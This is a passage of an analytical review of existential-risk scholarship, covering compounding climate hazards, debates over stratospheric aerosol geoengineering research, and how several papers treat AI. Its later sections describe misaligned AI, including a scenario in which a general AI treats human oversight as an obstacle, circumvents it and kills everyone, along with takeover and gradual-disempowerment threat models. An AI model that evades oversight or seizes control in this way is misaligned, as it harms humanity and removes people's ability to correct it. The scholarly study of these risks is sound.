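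The three processes also interact. Acidification damages coral and oyster reefs, which protect coasts by weakening waves, while climate change raises the sea and makes storms more severe. A coastal town could therefore lose its protection when it most needs it. Kareiva and Carranza call such combinations "double whammies", a term they take from the ecologist Robert Paine. In India in 2012, a heat wave increased demand for irrigation and air conditioning so much that the grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost electricity, which some of them had been using to keep cool.

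Kareiva and Carranza recommend designing systems with more variety, spare capacity and separation between their parts, so that one failure does not bring down the rest. They say global trade and increasingly similar diets are moving the world in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues make much the same point about monocultures, but the two papers differ on government. Kareiva and Carranza trust an engaged public and effective government to deal with known threats in time, so they worry more about ignorance than about greed or bad policy. Liu and colleagues count weak institutions among the main vulnerabilities. The response to climate change supports Liu and colleagues, since governments have known about the problem for decades and have still been slow to cut emissions.

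The ecosystem paper's examples are also much smaller in scale than its conclusion. The Indian blackout was a regional emergency that did not come close to ending civilisation. Kareiva and Carranza can call three boundaries existential partly because they count the end of civilisation "either regionally or globally", whereas the editors' definition excludes regional collapse. They show why a climate catastrophe might surprise people, but not whether humanity could recover from it.

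### Two papers on geoengineering

One response to climate change is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect and lowered the average global temperature by roughly half a degree for a few years. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) considers whether scientists should research this method. He assumes that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else, and admits that this assumption is controversial.

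Halstead puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from the environmental effects of climate change at around 1%, with estimates from below 1% to 3.5%. Warming of more than 6°C would produce temperatures far outside the experience of *Homo sapiens*. Aerosol injection could eliminate this environmental risk and make conflict over extreme warming less likely. But research into it might weaken governments' willingness to cut emissions, and deployment could itself lead to war. Halstead explained in *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk*, a discussion of the paper, that countries would need to keep up the injections for decades, perhaps a century, and agree on them throughout. The effects would differ between regions, and a country that suffered a drought or flood might blame the programme whether or not it was the cause.

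Halstead concludes that the decision is a case of "complex cluelessness", an idea from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. This means that there are plausible arguments that an action would make the future better and plausible arguments that it would make it worse, but no clear way to weigh them. With a coin toss, there is no reason to expect one side over the other, so the two possibilities cancel out. In the aerosol case there are many reasons on each side, and they are too different in kind to cancel. Halstead still finds a tentative case for research, provided that it begins with governance and security. This is sensible, since those are the questions that prevent a firmer answer, though even such research might make governments less willing to cut emissions.

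Halstead's most disputed claim is that people overstate the danger of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the injections suddenly stopped. Liu and colleagues list aerosol injection among active vulnerabilities because of this danger. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that a nuclear war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption could disable the system for a long time, leaving survivors to face sudden warming on top of the original disaster. The severity would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, could not determine whether aerosol injection would be worse than the warming it was meant to prevent, but thought it imprudent to rely on it heavily. Halstead is similarly uncertain, and this uncertainty is a stronger argument against depending on the method than against studying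 it.

Research also depends on whether scientists want to do it, which Currie discusses in *Geoengineering Tensions*. He examines SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project whose members planned to send up a tethered balloon with a kilometre-long hose and spray a small amount of water. The experiment posed no obvious danger, but in September 2011 its public funder postponed the launch because the team had not done enough to consult the public and discuss the possible effects. More than 50 campaigning organisations signed an open letter against the project, which they saw as a step away from cutting emissions. The team cancelled the launch in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application by one of the investigators.

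Currie points out that a prominent cancellation makes geoengineering research look like an even riskier career choice than it already is. The work is speculative, it needs field experiments that attract publicity, and it brings together several disciplines, whose hiring committees tend to value publications in their own main journals. Rules meant to make the research responsible could therefore drive away academics who would have done it carefully, and leave a future government to use a technology that nobody properly understands.

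Currie wants the people who write such rules to consider how the rules will change scientists' incentives, but he does not conclude that scientists should be free of them. One cancelled experiment cannot show how large this effect is, but it illustrates Liu and colleagues' warning that a safeguard can create a risk of its own.

### Reception

The vulnerability approach spread slowly at first. Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp, at CSER, counted 24 citations of Liu and colleagues' paper by May 2021, against 1,046 for Bostrom's two best-known papers on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it is unfair to a paper that was only three years old. By 2024, Beard and Hobson described the approach as "now widely adopted" in their note to the reprint, although their examples are other chapters in their own anthology. In 2023 the United Nations'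 disaster-risk office published a report on hazards with escalation potential, a closely related subject because whether a hazard escalates depends partly on the systems it strikes.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to use a wider range of definitions, methods and moral assumptions. They argue that the field's leading works concentrate on a few hazards and ignore progress in risk assessment elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, considers vulnerability, exposure and the risks of people's responses as well as hazards. Liu and colleagues discuss responses but leave them out of their formula, and both geoengineering papers show why responses matter.

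Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, rather than whether it is an existential risk. They criticise studies, including one by Halstead, that conclude climate change is not an existential risk because its direct effects, added together, would not kill everyone. They do not want people to stop studying hazards, however.

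Many researchers still put single large hazards first. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes risks that could destroy humanity's future directly from "risk factors" that make such a disaster more likely, and he prioritizes the direct risks. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, an online essay, argues similarly that ecological disasters are usually local and that only something far worse, such as a war or a biological weapon, could wipe out 99% of species. On this view, people who want to prevent extinction should focus on preventing the war or the attack. To cause extinction, a slow decline would also have to reach every isolated community and defeat every attempt to adapt over many decades, while an engineered virus might give people no time to respond.

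This is a strong argument about extinction, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Kareiva and Carranza describe a slow process that would plausibly kill everyone. It is less persuasive about a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which would also be existential. The essay allows that ecological collapse could be the final stress that, added to others, causes a catastrophe. If so, its importance depends on how severe the other stresses already are, and nobody on either side has found a reliable way to measure that.

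## How the papers treat artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a sudden catastrophe or contribute to a slow one. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh include artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in their list of knock-out events. Four of the papers they introduce also discuss AI, but differ on what the danger is and how urgent it is. When these papers appeared, each AI system was built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. General AI, which could do most intellectual tasks, was still hypothetical.

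### Weaponised AI

Avin and colleagues give AI the least attention. They consider some dangers from new technology, such as nuclear winter and engineered pandemics, relatively well established. They call others "more speculative", including accidents with advanced AI, its use as a weapon, and ill-judged geoengineering. Weaponised AI is the only AI risk among the eight scenarios on their grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. The grid omits misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with what people want.

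This also affects their remedies. Of the six measures on their second grid, two could help against an attack that used AI: making digital systems more resilient and restricting the spread of risky technologies. None concerns how to build an AI system that does what people want. The omission is easy to defend because the eight scenarios were only examples, but misaligned AI would have been a harder test of their scheme, which describes each threat partly by how it spreads around the world. Wind carries dust and travellers carry viruses, but an AI that could plan might choose between several routes and switch when people blocked one.

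### A colour scale for catastrophes

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) rate misaligned AI as the most serious danger. They wanted a simple way for the public, policymakers and experts from different fields to compare risks. They modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel devised to tell the public how much to worry about a particular asteroid or comet. The Torino scale combines the probability of an impact with its energy, so a large but unlikely impact can get the same colour as a smaller, more likely one.

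Turchin and Denkenberger rate whole classes of event, such as all asteroids, known and unknown. They start from the probability that an event will cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and match each colour to a level of action from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel. The December 2017 preprint gives these bands:

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Example |
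|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and deployment programmes | An asteroid like the one that struck at the end of the Cretaceous |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment | A supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
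| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | The AI control problem |
| Purple | Imminent | A war footing, with the economy organised around reducing the risk | A crisis about to start a world war |

Turchin and Denkenberger use wide probability bands because they think exact probabilities would mislead people. Nobody can work out the frequency of an event that has never happened and would leave no one to record it. Evidence is scarce even for fairly well-understood dangers. One estimate of how often an asteroid would kill at least 10,000 people in the contiguous United States ranged from once in 1,900 years to once in 520,000. A survey of researchers put the chance of human extinction this century at 19%, which they consider far too precise. Risks also affect one another, and those from new technology can grow quickly, so a single annual figure would soon be wrong.

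They also argue that people should prepare in much the same way whether an asteroid has a 5% or a 25% chance of hitting the Earth. This is sensible, but it counts against their scale. If the impact would cause extinction, the scale would rate a 5% chance orange and a 25% chance red, and the recommended action would change from a very large engineering project to rationing.

To include smaller disasters, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that any catastrophe that kills more than a billion people has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. They assume a 10% chance for a collapse of civilisation. These figures are mostly guesses. Just before proposing the 1%, they cite the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, which is at least a hundred times lower.

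### Why AI is red

The AI control problem is the difficulty of making a highly capable AI do what people want. Turchin and Denkenberger use it as their example of a red risk, which implies a probability of at least 10%. But a more detailed table in the preprint lists non-aligned AI at 1–10%, which would make it orange. They do not comment on the difference, although their rules allow it.

Severity is one reason to choose red. The detailed table lists AI among the catastrophes that would destroy all life on Earth, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider worse than human extinction alone because no other civilisation could then arise here. They also allow experts to agree on a colour when nobody can estimate the probability. AI is their main example, since expert estimates range from "inevitable" to "impossible". Urgency can also raise a rating, and they cite forecasts that general AI might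 arrive within two or three decades.

Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but together they make it hard to know what a red rating means. It could mean that a catastrophe is likely, that it is unlikely but exceptionally severe, or that experts are worried but cannot say how likely it is. Turchin and Denkenberger offer a calculation for asteroids but not for AI. For AI, they cite Bostrom and a few other writers and say that it is widely recognised as the most serious existential risk. The rating therefore mostly summarises the views of people who were already concerned. The recommended action also fits AI badly, since neither rationing nor population control would make an AI system safer.

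Turchin and Denkenberger reserve purple for emergencies such as the Cuban missile crisis or the discovery of a large asteroid heading for Earth. They knew of no purple risk in 2017. They write that AI would become one if people could be sure that it would reach a general, human-like level within a century and would probably be harmful. This use of purple is strange because the colour otherwise means imminent danger, and a century might leave plenty of time to prepare.

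There are also general objections to rating risks this way. Many organisations use risk matrices, tables that combine bands of probability with bands of severity, much as the Torino scale does. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which Turchin and Denkenberger cite only briefly, Louis Anthony Cox showed that such tables can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. They are especially unreliable when the worst events are the least likely, as is often true of catastrophes.

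The colour scale has the same problem. It would mark a danger with a 0.2% chance of causing extinction as orange, along with one with a 9% chance, although the second is 45 times as likely to cause extinction. A danger with an 11% chance would be red. The scale could help somebody explain why AI deserves more attention than asteroids, but a government could not use it to divide a budget between AI and engineered viruses.

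### Danger without superintelligence

Liu and colleagues agree that a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, but they don't think a catastrophe would require one. They think human-level AI would be more than enough to endanger humanity, and that specialised AI could do so in combination with other technologies or trends. In their view, researchers had defined the problem too narrowly, as a conflict between the goals of a superintelligence and those of humanity. Those researchers had therefore concentrated on whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, when human-level AI would arrive, and how people could control it. Liu and colleagues still consider this work necessary.

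The main example is surveillance. A government could prevent a catastrophe by combining automated hacking, drones, sensors and data analysis to find a group engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to identify and repress its opponents. The tools might also reveal where another country kept its nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so a country that could no longer hide its weapons might feel pressure to use them first in a crisis.

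Liu and colleagues also describe a less direct route, in which AI could put people out of work, spread propaganda, automate cyberattacks and upset the balance of power between countries. None of this would be an existential catastrophe, but it could make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of the people who regulate it. Governments might respond with rushed, counterproductive rules, and countries might find it harder to cooperate. That would leave them less able to deal with AI, climate change and engineered viruses.

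This account is plausible, and it explains how a danger from AI could grow without any AI system seeking power. But Liu and colleagues call these "brief examples" and do not estimate how likely any step is. Public anxiety could also reduce the danger by persuading governments to introduce useful safeguards sooner.

Their classification of misaligned AI is less convincing. They list it with launch-on-warning policies as an intentional vulnerability, meaning one that somebody knowingly maintains. Developers may well intend to build a powerful AI, but they do not intend it to be misaligned. The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails, because a government that accepts the danger gets stronger deterrence, whereas a developer gains nothing from an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

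Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues list AI as an indirect exposure, a side effect of arrangements made for another purpose. This fits better. Their category of negligence would also fit better if developers took too little care. The difference matters for law because a legislature might ban something people do on purpose, but it would deal with carelessness by setting safety standards and holding developers liable for damage.

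### A view from the Human Brain Project

Most of the contributors wrote about AI from outside the field, but Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018), in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, wrote from inside a project that they thought could contribute significantly to AI's development. The Human Brain Project was one of the European Union's largest research programmes. According to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*, it ran from 2013 to 2023 and had more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million. It first emphasised simulating the brain from the bottom up, but later concentrated on digital tools for neuroscience.

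One of the project's 12 subprojects dealt with ethics and society. *Beyond Research Ethics*, by members of that subproject, describes four areas of work: foresight, philosophical reflection, public engagement, and helping researchers manage ethical issues. Aicardi and colleagues came from the foresight and ethics management teams, and they used machine intelligence as an example to show how the two worked together. The foresight team used scenarios and discussions to get scientists and engineers thinking about where their research might lead, while the ethics managers helped them deal with problems as the work went on. The foresight work also helped create a group that considered possible dual uses of research across the project.

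Aicardi and colleagues call the growing speculation about general AI "somewhat premature". They think it distracts people from the more pressing social and ethical problems of specialised AI, which was spreading and improving quickly. This view suits the process they describe, because a research team can change how it handles data or whom it works with, but has less to decide about general AI, which nobody knows how to build.

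Aicardi and colleagues assess the limitations of their own approach, which helps anyone who wants to copy it. But they helped run the process, and evidence from a single project cannot show what its scientists would have done without that process. Such a process also reaches only the people who take part. Commercial developers of large language models, who were outside the Human Brain Project, later built the systems that made general AI a practical concern.

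Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept the warning that too much attention to one danger can hide others, but do not think researchers have to choose between them. They argue that involvement in a technology's near-term development may also help people avoid its long-term dangers, because it brings experts and the public into decisions at every stage and makes it more likely that somebody will notice a potential catastrophe in time. The argument is most persuasive when one measure serves both purposes. For example, an independent test of an AI system before its release could look for both bias and dangerous capabilities.

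The dispute continued after the special issue. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, by 2023 existential risk from AI was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. In an editorial the same year, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the risks that AI already posed. Aicardi and colleagues had made much the same complaint, but general AI no longer seemed so remote.

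### How the judgements look in 2026

As of late 2026, the distinction between general and specialised AI no longer separates distant dangers from present ones. The leading models are general-purpose systems that can write software, prove mathematical theorems and work as agents for long periods with little supervision. The same model can help a criminal find a flaw in a bank's software and raise questions about whether people will be able to control its successors. Aicardi and colleagues were right that less capable systems deserved attention in 2018, but their judgement that speculation about general AI was premature now looks mistaken.

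Ó hÉigeartaigh's own writing shows how the field's emphasis has changed. He and five others wrote the 2018 classification, which had no entry for misaligned AI. In his 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, he describes the loss of control of a general AI as the most discussed AI scenario and the one most directly linked to extinction. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. It might then alter the Earth's environment for its own purposes and kill everyone, out of indifference rather than hatred.

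The review also describes two ways AI could make other dangers worse. People could use it to fight more destructive wars, or it could contribute to military escalation. It could also advance sciences such as biology faster than people can understand and govern the results. For the military danger, Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 chapter co-written by Maas, who, with two co-authors, had raised the threat to nuclear deterrence in the special issue. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the two 2018 frameworks in a separate discussion of how several stresses might combine.

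Ord's figures allow a rough check on Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale. He put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten, exactly on the boundary between orange and red. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. On the scale's probability bands, those researchers would colour AI red.

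Other leading researchers think such outcomes are highly unlikely, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that Ord's estimates include some guesswork. The argument assumes that people can build very capable general systems. Progress in AI since 2018 has made that assumption much less speculative, but it has not shown how likely people are to lose control of such systems. Red is therefore a fair summary of what many experts fear, though it does not measure the risk.

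### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Much of the discussion still concerns a sudden seizure of power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the unstated assumptions behind ideas of existential risk from AI and found that these ideas centre on power-seeking systems taking control of critical infrastructure or all of humanity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Seth Lazar objects that many such theories are deterministic. Some of their supporters think they can predict that a superintelligence will end human life without knowing anything about the society that builds it. Liu and colleagues studied institutions as well as machines for a similar reason.

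In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence escapes human control. An accumulative one develops as many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. This closely resembles a boring apocalypse, with AI causing many of the minor shocks.

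In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual catastrophe that might not involve a shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create and take part. If AI systems took over more of these roles, that dependence would weaken, and people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Companies that replaced their workers could also use their wealth to press for laws that suited them, so a loss of influence in one area could speed up losses in others. Liu and colleagues had listed a related danger in 2018, that political and economic competition might begin with legitimate goals and then pursue them in increasingly perverse ways.

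These gradual accounts are hard to test, because each early step might look like ordinary economic or political change. People might also notice the harm and reverse it, which would be impossible after a successful takeover. But if the accounts are right, solving the control problem would not be enough, because most people could lose their say in how society was run even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.
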